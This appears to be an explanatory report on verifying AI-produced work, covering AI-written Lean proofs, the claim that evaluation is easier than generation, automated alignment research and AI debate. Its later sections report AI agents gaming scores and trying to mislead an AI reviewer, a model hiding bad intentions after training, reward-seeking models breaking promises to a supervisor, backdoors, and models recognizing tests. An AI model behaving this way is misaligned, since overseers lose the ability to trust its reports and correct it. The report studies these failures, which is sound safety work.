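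One of the results that AI systems proved and formalized in November 2026 is VP ≠ VNP. It concerns two ways of turning a matrix, a square table of numbers, into a single number. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a table with 20 rows, each formula has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms, but a standard shortcut computes the determinant in a few thousand operations. In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut that uses only addition and multiplication.

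Nobody could establish this by trying out shortcuts, since the next one might work. On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's shows that an *n* × *n* permanent needs at least about

2^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3))

operations, for some positive constant *c*. A polynomial such as *n*^*k* is the same as 2^(*k* log *n*). However large *k* is, (log *n*)^(4/3) eventually outgrows *k* log *n* by any factor, so no polynomial number of operations is enough.

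Both proofs came with Lean versions. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) writes that the Lean versions certify the proofs well beyond what a journal would normally demand. He expects people to keep denying that AI could have solved the problem, and says that his patience "for arguing with the flat-earthers is at an end", though he would still listen to experts who found a technical fault.

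The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, shows how much checking has changed since the Kepler referees. Levent Alpöge released it on November 20, 2026, as 17 million lines of Lean code written with Anthropic's model Claude. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several checking programs, written separately in different programming languages, had accepted the proof. One of these programs checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

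The separate checkers are useful because a checker can contain mistakes too. A bug in Lean's kernel, for example, came to light in August. Programs by different authors are unlikely to have the same bug, so their agreement is much stronger evidence than repeated runs of one program.

Most mathematicians still have to trust the checkers. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman says he believes theorems verified in Lean, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" because he doesn't know a result is true until he has studied it. In Goldman's terms, this is indirect evaluation, but an unusually good kind, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check and skill in debate doesn't affect the result.

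### What people still have to judge

As El Louadi pointed out, people still have to decide whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows how easily a formal statement can be wrong, using Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. A plausible two-line version in Lean says this about all "natural numbers". But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean would reject any proof of it, which protects against this mistake. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous, because it may have a valid proof, which Lean would accept.

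The Xena post, by a mathematician who works on formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem, recommends asking four questions about any Lean proof, especially one written by AI. Does the formal statement match the one in the paper? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement and not some other one? Do the checkers accept the proof? Only the first question needs much human judgement, but people often skip it. Of 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but somebody who read only "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed so.

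The difficulty of the first question depends on the theorem. Lean's standard library already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had examined. By contrast, the statement of a result that classifies all "finite simple groups", the building blocks of finite symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reports never having met anyone who had carefully checked all of them. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the AI proved the theorem, since a mistake in one would probably have made the theorem false.

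Physicists faced this problem with Yang–Mills theory, which describes the forces between the smallest particles. In autumn 2026 OpenAI gave a committee of five experts a proof that the theory in its pure quantum form is mathematically well defined, which physicists had long assumed. The committee kept the proof private while it compared the formal definitions with the standard ones. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, report that the theorem OpenAI offered as the test was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

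If the committee had only run the code, it would have found nothing wrong. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction, a problem that no proof checker is designed to detect.

The written version of a proof needs separate checking as well. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave an AI model a bad proof of a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is negative between −1 and 1. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the result. This verified the theorem but not the original argument, which was still wrong.

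Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean version requires five. They don't say that the paper is wrong, and the main theorem doesn't depend on whether four are enough. But someone who wants to use the four-derivative estimate elsewhere can't rely on Lean for it.

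A proof can also pass checking without teaching anyone much. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, a researcher asks what one of OpenAI's proofs reveals about quantum information and answers, "I have no idea." Rubinstein's (2026) *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* is a guide to the Riemann proof for human readers. Its second draft, dated two days after the announcement, was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen steps that it didn't prove. Mathematicians knew within a day that the theorem was true, but they will need much longer to understand why.

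### The case that checking is easier

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluation is generally easier than generation, meaning producing the work. If so, people could let AI systems do research that they couldn't do themselves, and still judge the results. Leike begins with an analogy from computer science. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems can't be solved quickly, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. Aaronson puts its probability at 96%.

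Suppose you have forty numbers and want to know whether some of them add up to one million. There are about a trillion combinations to try. But if someone finds one that works, you can check it with a calculator.

Leike thinks the same is true well outside mathematics. Spectators can see who is winning a football match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build. Companies judge their employees with far less effort than the work takes. He points out that a NeurIPS paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet two committees agree on most decisions. But much of that agreement is chance, as the comparison with drawing lots showed.

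The principle fails in one of his own examples. Without laboratory equipment, buyers of nutritional supplements can't tell whether a pill contains the ingredients on its label, and he notes that the market is full of poor products.

Critics quickly pointed out a weakness in the analogy with NP. Computer scientists defined NP as the problems whose solutions are easy to check, so we can't use it to learn whether most problems are like that. A single example can prove that something exists, but you have to rule out every possibility to prove that it doesn't. So if your friend says that *no* combination of the forty numbers adds up to a million, she may have nothing to show you, and you might have to search for yourself.

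A proof can do that, as the proofs of VP ≠ VNP did for shortcuts to the permanent. Outside mathematics, people rarely have one.

Critics also object that checking a proposal may take a tenth of the work of producing it and still be too hard for the people who have to check it. The referees of Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture had a much easier job than Hales did, but they couldn't finish checking the proof.

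### Software security and ciphers

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* uses Instagram as an example of work that is easy to check. A team needs years to write the code for such a website, but anyone can quickly see whether it works. A user can't see whether it is secure, though, because that would require knowing that no input lets an intruder in.

Heartbleed, a flaw in the software that many websites used to encrypt their traffic, shows how hard checking can be. A browser could send a server a short message and ask for it back, to confirm that the connection was still open. The request included the message's length, which the server didn't verify. An attacker could send one word, say it was 64,000 characters long, and get back the word followed by whatever came next in the server's memory, which sometimes included passwords. A developer added this code at the end of 2011, and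 a colleague reviewed it. Anyone could read it, but nobody reported the flaw until 2014.

Once somebody pointed out the missing check, a competent programmer could confirm the problem in minutes. Leike (2023) makes this point about bugs in general in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, and hopes that AI systems can point them out. This works for flaws that the AI reports, but if it reports none, the reviewer still doesn't know whether there are any.

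In principle, programmers could prove that their software is secure, as mathematicians prove theorems. But they would first have to write down exactly what "secure" means for that software, which can take as much work as writing the program. The Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines to state, so if a computer verified a 17-million-line proof of it, people would have very little to check by hand. With software, people often have to check a much larger share by hand.

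Ciphers are harder to judge. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer, observed that anyone can invent a cipher they can't break themselves. In 1998, when the US government was looking for a new standard cipher, Deutsche Telekom submitted one called Magenta, and cryptographers found a weakness in it at the conference where it was presented. The government eventually chose the cipher now called AES, which has survived more than 25 years of attacks, but nobody has proved that it is secure. Cryptographers trust it because so many skilled people have tried to break it and failed. They also spent decades learning what kinds of attack to look for, which arguably took more effort than designing AES.

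Leike accepts that in cryptography, checking is sometimes harder than producing. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than recognizing that the scrambled data was once a dog. An audience member pointed out in 2023 that digital signatures work the other way, because anyone can check one but only the holder of a secret key can produce it. Cryptographers designed them to be easy to check, and other work can sometimes be designed that way too.

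This suggests a reply to the critics. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. But a customer who needs a program that stops doesn't have to judge every possible program. She can reject any she can't follow and ask for a simpler one. If enough good work comes in a form that is easy to check, a judge can turn away the rest. She will lose some good proposals this way, and she is protected only if she can recognize the cases she doesn't understand, whereas the customers of a flawed cipher usually think they understand it well enough.

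Leike also argues that if people couldn't evaluate alignment research, a person who solved the problem would be unable to convince anyone else. This argument may not extend to work from a source that readers don't trust. Colleagues make honest mistakes, but they rarely search for an idea whose mistakes a particular reader will miss. Readers rely on this without noticing, and they can't count on it when they don't trust the source. Leike also warns that such work may be much harder to evaluate. For example, someone who controls only the random numbers used to train an AI model can hide a "backdoor" in it, and a reviewer who has never heard of this trick would see nothing wrong with the code.

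### Base rates and selection

The formula from the beginning of the report shows how much this can matter. Suppose a judge passes 90% of good proposals and 10% of bad ones, a better record than most of the reviewers described earlier. The table shows what happens to 1,000 proposals.

| Share of proposals that are good | Share of bad ones the judge passes | Good proposals passed | Bad proposals passed | Share of passed proposals that are good |
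|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 270 | 70 | 79% |
| 1% | 10% | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 30% | 50% | 270 | 350 | 44% |
| 1% | 50% | 9 | 495 | 2% |

In the second row, good proposals are so rare that she passes eleven bad ones for each good one. To bring the share of good proposals among those she passes back to 79%, she would have to pass only about one bad proposal in 420 while still passing 90% of the good ones. Good proposals are likely to be this rare for hard problems, because few people or machines have a good solution.

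In the third row, good proposals are as common as in the first, but someone has selected the bad ones to look good, and half of them pass. A producer can achieve this without much skill. If each draft of a bad proposal has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of seven drafts will pass is 52%. A producer who can predict the judge's verdicts could test drafts privately and submit only one that she will like.

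Testing the judge beforehand may not reveal the problem. If she is tested on ordinary proposals, she will still pass only 10% of the bad ones. Her error rate rises only when she judges proposals selected to get past her, and training an AI system on human approval can select for such proposals even if nobody intends it.

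## Is checking AI alignment research a special case?

One plan for making very powerful AI systems safe is to have each generation of AI help study the next. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, which Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published in May 2026, describes how this might work. AI agents and human researchers study a new model and estimate the probability that it is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues a goal of its own. If the probability looks low enough, the company releases the model, which then helps study its successor. At first people would choose the goals and weigh the evidence. Later the agents would do more of this, and people would be more like a funding agency reading a laboratory's reports.

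At every step, somebody has to judge whether the research is right. Some researchers expect this to be about as hard as judging biology or physics, while others think alignment research lacks the safeguards that let other sciences recover from their mistakes.

### Three kinds of research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. They can judge some work just by checking whether a number has improved, such as a measure of how well a model predicts text from the internet. To judge what he calls normal science, they have to interpret experiments, ask whether a hypothesis fits the data and think of new tests. He includes mathematics in this category because its methods of checking are strong. People have to judge conceptual research, such as philosophy or predictions about the distant future, by thinking and arguing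 alone, because they can't run a decisive test before they have to make up their minds.

Alignment research includes all three. Researchers can measure how often a model flatters its users and try to reduce it. They can also run experiments, one of which found that training a model not to state bad intentions in its written reasoning taught it to hide them, and it kept cheating. But when they try to work out how a system much cleverer than people might go wrong, they have little to test.

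Whether research is conceptual in this sense depends on the evidence available to the people judging it. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it would not count as conceptual here because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. Research can also change category as evidence becomes available. For years, people discussed models that fake good behaviour during training before any model was capable enough for them to study this.

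Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about everything except the conceptual work. People have a good record of judging normal science, and alignment researchers have an advantage over biologists because they can inspect any part of a model and run many experiments quickly. He hopes AI agents can do a huge amount of experimental work on evaluation methods, which people could then use to judge the conceptual research.

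### Judging the work and judging its source

Carlsmith also distinguishes between judging a piece of work and judging the process that produced it. A physicist can check the accuracy of a string theory textbook by reading it, while someone else might ask who wrote and reviewed it. This is close to the distinction between direct and indirect evaluation, but Carlsmith adds that judging the work and judging the process depend on each other. Suppose a murder suspect gives the police a long, consistent alibi. The alibi is convincing partly because few people could invent so much detail without contradicting themselves. If the suspect were far cleverer than the detective, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence.

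When researchers judge a colleague's paper, they can usually assume the colleague was trying to get it right. They have less reason to assume this about an AI agent, so they have to examine its work more closely or learn more about the agent. They could train a model on easy physics problems, test it on harder ones that people can still mark, and use the result to estimate how it will do on problems nobody can mark. This test would be misleading if the model deliberately behaved well only on problems people could mark. Researchers could also look for signs of deception in the model's internal activity.

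Carlsmith finds it reassuring that other sciences face the same problem. AI companies want agents that can look for cancer treatments and devise business strategies, and a model that flatters its users or cheats on tests is bad at both. The companies therefore have a strong commercial reason to improve evaluation in general. But he finds this only partly reassuring, because a company can try again if an agent's mistake ruins a training run, but may not get a second chance after a mistake about whether a powerful model is safe. Better evaluation methods may also come too late, after AI has become dangerous.

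### Does evidence settle disputes in normal science?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that Carlsmith's three categories distract from what matters, which is how easily people can verify progress. In his account, a few biologists or geologists with good judgement often work out the truth from hints before their colleagues are convinced. Those few then collect more evidence, and more direct evidence, until the others have to give in. If someone rejects seven lines of evidence for moving continents, a geologist can go to the middle of the Atlantic and bring back an eighth. Philosophers have no such evidence to collect, so bad ideas survive. It also never becomes common knowledge whose judgement was bad, so people with bad judgement can rise to senior posts and hire others like themselves.

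Continental drift fits this account well, since the magnetic stripes persuaded most geologists within a few years. The Lysenko affair is a poor fit, because good evidence did not help Soviet geneticists while the government supported their opponent. Carlsmith agrees that ease of verification is what matters, and he attributes it to experiments and formal methods such as proof. His view differs from this account more in tone than in substance. Byrnes doubts that human institutions can make steady progress without nearly foolproof verification. If he is right, that is very bad news for the conceptual part of alignment research.

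John Wentworth, who also works on alignment, objects that normal science needs conceptual judgement too. He looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between them, and found two answers, about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. He thinks the researchers who got 1 millisecond had measured how long the chemical took to leave the gap between two cells and assumed that the cells had reabsorbed it, when most of it had drifted out of the gap. A scientist who trusted only experiments could repeat both measurements, get the same two numbers and conclude that biology is messy. To explain the difference, someone has to suspect that one group was not measuring what it thought it was.

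Carlsmith replies that people need conceptual thinking to come up with this explanation, but can probably test it once somebody suggests it. Wentworth answers that this covers only the ideas an AI system offers. When he asks a model whether a paper has overlooked something, he can usually check any mistake it identifies, but if it finds none, he can't tell whether it is right, and he has seen models miss serious confusions. Reviewers of the software that contained the Heartbleed bug likewise couldn't tell whether the code was sound until somebody pointed out the flaw.

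Wentworth's example also gives Carlsmith some support. If biologists need conceptual judgement, companies that want to sell AI for biology will have to teach the AI that judgement, and alignment researchers may benefit.

### Why AI mistakes may be harder to find

Bowkis and colleagues set aside the possibility that agents sabotage their own research. They argue that agents with no hidden goals could still produce a convincing safety assessment that is wrong. Human researchers make such mistakes too, but the paper gives five reasons why people may find it harder to catch an AI system's mistakes.

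One difference is that developers train AI models partly on what people approve of, so the models learn to avoid the mistakes that people notice. Suppose an agent's early work contains 100 mistakes. Reviewers catch 80% of the 80 obvious ones and 10% of the 20 subtle ones, so they find 66. Training then removes 90% of the obvious mistakes and 10% of the subtle ones. Of the 26 that remain, reviewers find about eight, which is less than a third, compared with two-thirds before training.

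The work has improved, and 18 mistakes now get past the reviewers instead of 34. But the reviewers now find eight mistakes instead of 66, so they may conclude that the work is eight times better, even though the number they miss has fallen only by about half. If training also teaches the agent new mistakes that reviewers can't see, the number they miss can rise while the number they find keeps falling.

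Agents may also make unfamiliar mistakes. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Anyone could fix this in seconds, but a reviewer might not look for it because a human researcher would be unlikely to do it. Other clues are harder to spot. Models can sometimes tell who wrote a text from details that people overlook, so a model might recognize a test by its style.

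A third worry is that the mistakes will be correlated. Copies of one model have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each find no scheming in a new model, but that all rely on one theory of how AI agents behave. Suppose the model starts with a 50% chance of scheming, and that each paper would always clear a safe model but would also clear a scheming one 20% of the time. If the papers err independently, the probability that the model is scheming falls to about one in ten million. But if there is a 5% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case all ten papers would clear any model, the probability is about one in 21, and another hundred papers based on the same theory would hardly change it.

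Something similar happened in finance before 2008. To estimate how likely mortgages were to fail together, analysts used data from years when house prices had only risen. Their estimates were reasonable for those years, but many turned out wrong at once when prices fell.

The volume of AI research adds to the problem. Reviewers may hurry, and nobody can trace all the shared assumptions in thousands of papers. People could ask an agent to pick the few papers that matter, but they would then depend on its choice. If an agent invents a flawed measure of safety, every later study that relies on it will inherit the flaw.

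One reader of the paper replied that people will know some AI research is bad and will discount all of it. A million AI papers might then influence them only as much as a few thousand human ones, so the main result would be wasted effort rather than false confidence. This is plausible for people who can wait, but a company about to release a model has a reason to discount the research less.

Finally, people may be unable to follow some of the arguments. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of untrained online workers could evaluate new work in string theory, even with AI systems debating it for them. He thinks physicists might be in the same position with string theory produced by an AI system. The proof checker Lean can check a long proof that people can't follow, but nobody knows how to write "this model is safe" as a theorem.

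### Outcomes that are unsafe to observe

Scientists often recover from mistakes because their predictions eventually fail. Nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled through a substance called the aether, and gave up the idea after Albert Michelson and Edward Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. The mistake did little harm in the meantime. But if people wrongly decide that a very powerful AI system is safe, they may discover the mistake only through a catastrophe.

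Charlie Griffin, also at the UK AI Security Institute, describes this as a trade-off in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*. The most direct way to test a drug is to give it to patients, but some may die. Testing it on cells in a dish is safe but less informative. Developers who want to make AI more capable can choose from a wide range of tests. To build a system that makes money, they could let it trade with pretend money, then real money, and finally let it try to increase a company's value. Even vague tasks, such as writing a good document on company culture, should eventually affect profits. The most direct test of whether a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than people) is safe would be to release it and see whether it causes a disaster.

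Doctors faced a milder form of this problem with the heart drugs described earlier. They judged the drugs by the number of extra heartbeats and were misled until a trial counted deaths. Alignment researchers have plenty of similar indirect measures, but for the systems that worry them most, they can't run a trial that directly measures the outcome they care about.

The difficulty of checking AI alignment research has at least one precedent. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists calculated whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. Nobody could test this safely, so the army had to take the physicists' word for it. But the physicists had a well-tested theory of nuclear reactions, and alignment researchers have nothing comparable.

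How much this difference matters depends on how closely each new model resembles the last. If AI improves in small steps, researchers can study failures in models that are too weak to do great harm, and what they learn should mostly apply to the next model. If a new model can suddenly do something dangerous that no earlier model could, those lessons may not help. People who think a catastrophe is very unlikely also have less reason to see alignment as different from other engineering.

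### Yudkowsky's challenge

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of superintelligence, sees a problem in training, before anyone releases a system. In 2025 he asked Joshua Clymer, who had argued that people could hand alignment research over to AI, how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could train an AI to give good ones.

Yudkowsky imagined the charitable funder Open Philanthropy in 2020, which he described as expecting human-level AI in 2050, although the forecast he had in mind covered a wide range of dates. In his example, the funder holds essay contests to find out what it has got wrong, and the judges always give the prize to someone who says AI is even less of a worry than the funder thinks. The funder then trains an AI system on the judges' decisions. Developers who can recognize a solution can often train a system to produce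 one. These judges can't recognize a correct answer, so Yudkowsky expects the system to learn to exploit the flaws in their judgement rather than to tell them they are mistaken.

Clymer agreed that training a system to say what the judges want to hear would not work. He suggested training it to imitate how good researchers improve their views over time. In his illustration, an AI system first imitates three months of work by Yudkowsky. Copies of that system then build and check one that imitates six months of his work, and so on until a system can imitate decades of it. Each system differs only a little from the one before, so the copies mainly have to check that the new one isn't just pretending to share their aims. Clymer thought people could learn to detect such pretence.

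Wentworth objected that ten people working for three months can't always do what one person does in six, and that a system made of safe parts isn't necessarily safe. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the discussion took place, asked what people should do when they catch a model scheming. If they train it to stop, they may only teach it to hide, and they won't know which has happened. Another participant suggested using a scheming detector only to choose between training methods, never as a training target. This probably makes training less likely to produce a model that can fool the detector, but it doesn't rule one out.

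Clymer later said he did not expect anyone to use his exact scheme. He expected developers to train AI systems mostly on tasks with checkable answers and to add some human supervision at the end. This answers part of Yudkowsky's challenge, because a system that learned to reason from checkable tasks might notice that the judges are wrong, just as a student can learn to reason from a textbook and then disagree with its author. The judges would still need a reason to believe the system. They could get one only from evidence that systems that do well on checkable tasks also do well on tasks without checkable answers, and researchers have just begun to collect such evidence.

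### Research agents at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment from April in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. The weaker model's position resembles that of people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems cleverer than they are. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as it could have if trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, while the copies of Claude reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

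The agents' best method also worked on mathematics, where it scored 0.94, and less well on programming, where it scored 0.47. But in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that one of the top methods gained only half a point on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-scale commercial model, a gain that could easily have been due to chance. Some agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer.

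In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) reported a larger experiment. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of failure in small models, including deception, flattery and leaks of private information. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, reading earlier research, proposing training methods and comparing results. Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure.

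The researchers measured what share of the gap to perfect performance a method closed on each benchmark, then scored the method by the geometric mean of these shares, which penalizes uneven results. A method that closes 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another scores √(0.8 × 0.2), or 40%, while one that closes the whole gap on one and none on the other scores 0. The agents never saw the test questions. For each failure, the researchers also kept one more benchmark secret from the agents.

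The agents tried 1,601 methods. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark too. The methods that the researchers chose for further tests also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly held up in conversations where another AI system tried to provoke the failure. When the agents worked with one benchmark instead of several, the improvement didn't carry over.

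The researchers also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures, from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea for each failure. The comparison favours the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, and because the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores.

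This supports Carlsmith's optimism about research where people can measure success. It is much weaker evidence about the rest of alignment research, because people had already decided which failures to look for and how to measure them, and they can't do that for failures nobody has thought of.

Some of the checks were also weak. The researchers rejected methods that clearly made a model worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions. But each test had only a few hundred questions, so a drop counted as clear only if it was at least roughly 11 to 13 points. The winning methods passed in all ten cases, even though they lowered the instruction-following score every time, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but it is hard to explain all ten that way.

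An AI monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent repeated the same run hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the AI reviewer that approved its plans. The monitor found no cheating behind the winning methods. However, the agents, the reviewer, the monitor and the system that tried to provoke failures were all versions of Claude, so they may have had the same blind spots.

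In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The plan to let each generation of AI study the next requires weaker systems to improve stronger ones in this way. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise that score, so the score may exaggerate how much the model's behaviour improved.

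### Learning to please the grader

A good alignment score means less if the model has learned to predict what earns a good score. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's work, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more common. Developers hope the model learns to do what they intend, but it may instead learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards the right things, nobody can tell which it has learned by watching its behaviour.

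Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. From these, one copy learned that graders reward one style of programming while users prefer another, and the other copy learned the reverse. For a style *f*, the measure is

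(share of *f* when the grader prefers *f*) − (share of *f* when the grader prefers the alternative).

The result is positive if the model follows the grader, negative if it follows the users, and about zero if it ignores both. The team could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt, but models often recognize that as a test. In one such case, a model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that.

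The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 programming evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the choice was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, later versions behaved much like earlier ones.

Another experiment tested honesty by making the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, which it then needed to finish its task. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finished tasks, but only 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78 between the two versions.

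Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that a model like the late version may keep its promises in a test only because it infers that somebody is grading honesty. The public could not use these versions, and safety training might have changed the result. The trend was also stronger in some evaluations than in others. But the method picked out a model that another group had deliberately trained to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

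People try to please their graders too. A scientist who needs a job may choose the analysis that a journal will like. But she also has to consider her long-term reputation, and her colleagues have a lifetime's experience of judging people like her. In alignment research, the AI agent that writes a safety study may be closely related to the model it studies, and people have only a few years' experience of judging either.

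### What is shared and what is new

Most of the problems Bowkis and colleagues describe would also arise if AI agents wrote medical papers. Training would favour papers that doctors approve of, some of the mistakes would be unfamiliar, and copies of the same model would repeat them. But doctors could still test the papers' claims in trials. Philosophers have always lacked decisive tests, but a mistake about free will rarely harms anyone. Research on the safety of future AI systems also lacks decisive tests, and mistakes in it could do more harm than mistakes in medicine.

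The AI systems that alignment researchers study may also detect that they are being studied and change their behaviour, which a tumour in a clinical trial can't do. Software in Volkswagen's cars detected official emissions tests, but testing the cars on the road exposed the deception. The equivalent test for a sufficiently powerful AI system, observing it in real use, may be too dangerous to run.

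| Difficulty | Medicine | Mathematics | Philosophy | Alignment research | Shared or new? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decisive test | Trials settle many questions | Proofs settle most questions | Usually no test | Experiments on current models, mostly argument about future ones | Shared with philosophy |
| Misleading measures | Yes, such as extra heartbeats | Occasionally, if a formal statement is wrong | No agreed measure | Yes, such as benchmarks | Shared with medicine |
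| Work selected for approval | Yes, by journals and sponsors | Less, because proofs can be checked | Yes, by other philosophers | Yes, and through the training of AI agents | Shared, but stronger with AI authors |
| Errors in common | Yes, as with ulcers | Fewer, with separately written checkers | Yes, within schools of thought | Yes, especially among copies of one model | Shared, but stronger with AI authors |
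| Too much to read | Yes | Yes, but computers can check formal proofs | Less so far | Yes, if agents do most of the research | Shared |
| Arguments people can't follow | Rarely | Sometimes, but computers can check them | Sometimes | Possibly, with no computer check of safety | Partly new |
| Harm from observing a failure | Serious, but a trial can stop | Little | Little | Possibly a catastrophe nobody can reverse | New in scale |
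| Subject reacts to the test | Patients may, tumours don't | No | No | Yes, if the model recognizes it | Mostly new |

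## Can a weaker judge be helped to evaluate stronger work?

People who can't evaluate an AI system's research alone might be able to with help, some of it from other AI systems. The best-studied method is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In a debate, two AI systems argue about a question in front of a judge who knows less than either of them.

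### How a debate works

Both systems see the question and state their answers. They take turns making statements, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Developers train the systems to win, so if honest answers win more often, training should produce a system that answers honestly. People can then use its answers without holding a debate each time.

Suppose two AIs are debating whether a new drug prevents deaths after a heart attack. One says it does, because 30 of the 460 patients who took it died (6.5%), compared with 45 of the 500 who took a placebo (9%). Its opponent replies that the trial began with 500 patients in each group, so the researchers must have left out 40 who took the drug. The first AI explains that those patients stopped taking it early. The opponent then points to an appendix table showing that 16 of the 40 died. With them included, 46 of the 500 patients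 in the drug group died, one more than in the placebo group. The judge can check this by reading the table and adding 16 to 30, even if she knows nothing about cardiology.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend every part of a false argument, while an honest opponent needs only one flaw and can choose where to look. If an argument has 1,000 steps and each round narrows the dispute to a tenth of what is left, the judge has a single step to check after three rounds. Debate could therefore help when an argument is too long to read or the judge doesn't know where to look, as long as the opponent finds the flaw and the judge recognizes it.

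Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. They assign it the wrong answer half the time, because a real judge wouldn't know whether to trust it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which stronger advisers made judges less accurate, because the judges agreed with them more often.

### Experiments with human judges

Two early studies of short debates between people found no clear benefit. Julian Michael and colleagues did find a benefit in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), where human debaters could quote from a story that the judge couldn't read. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing from a single adviser. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues ran a similar experiment with AI debaters, and human judges got 88% of the answers right, compared with 60% without help.

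In these experiments, a debater could help just by quoting the right passage from a text hidden from the judge. When no text was hidden, debate was not significantly better than asking a weak AI judge the question directly, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind review of the evidence. That is a problem for checking AI research, because reviewers can usually read the whole paper but lack the skill to evaluate it.

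*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on people with strong opinions. Its 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical, assessed claims, for example that cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. The AI systems could quote scientific sources, so they still had an advantage over the judges in information as well as skill.

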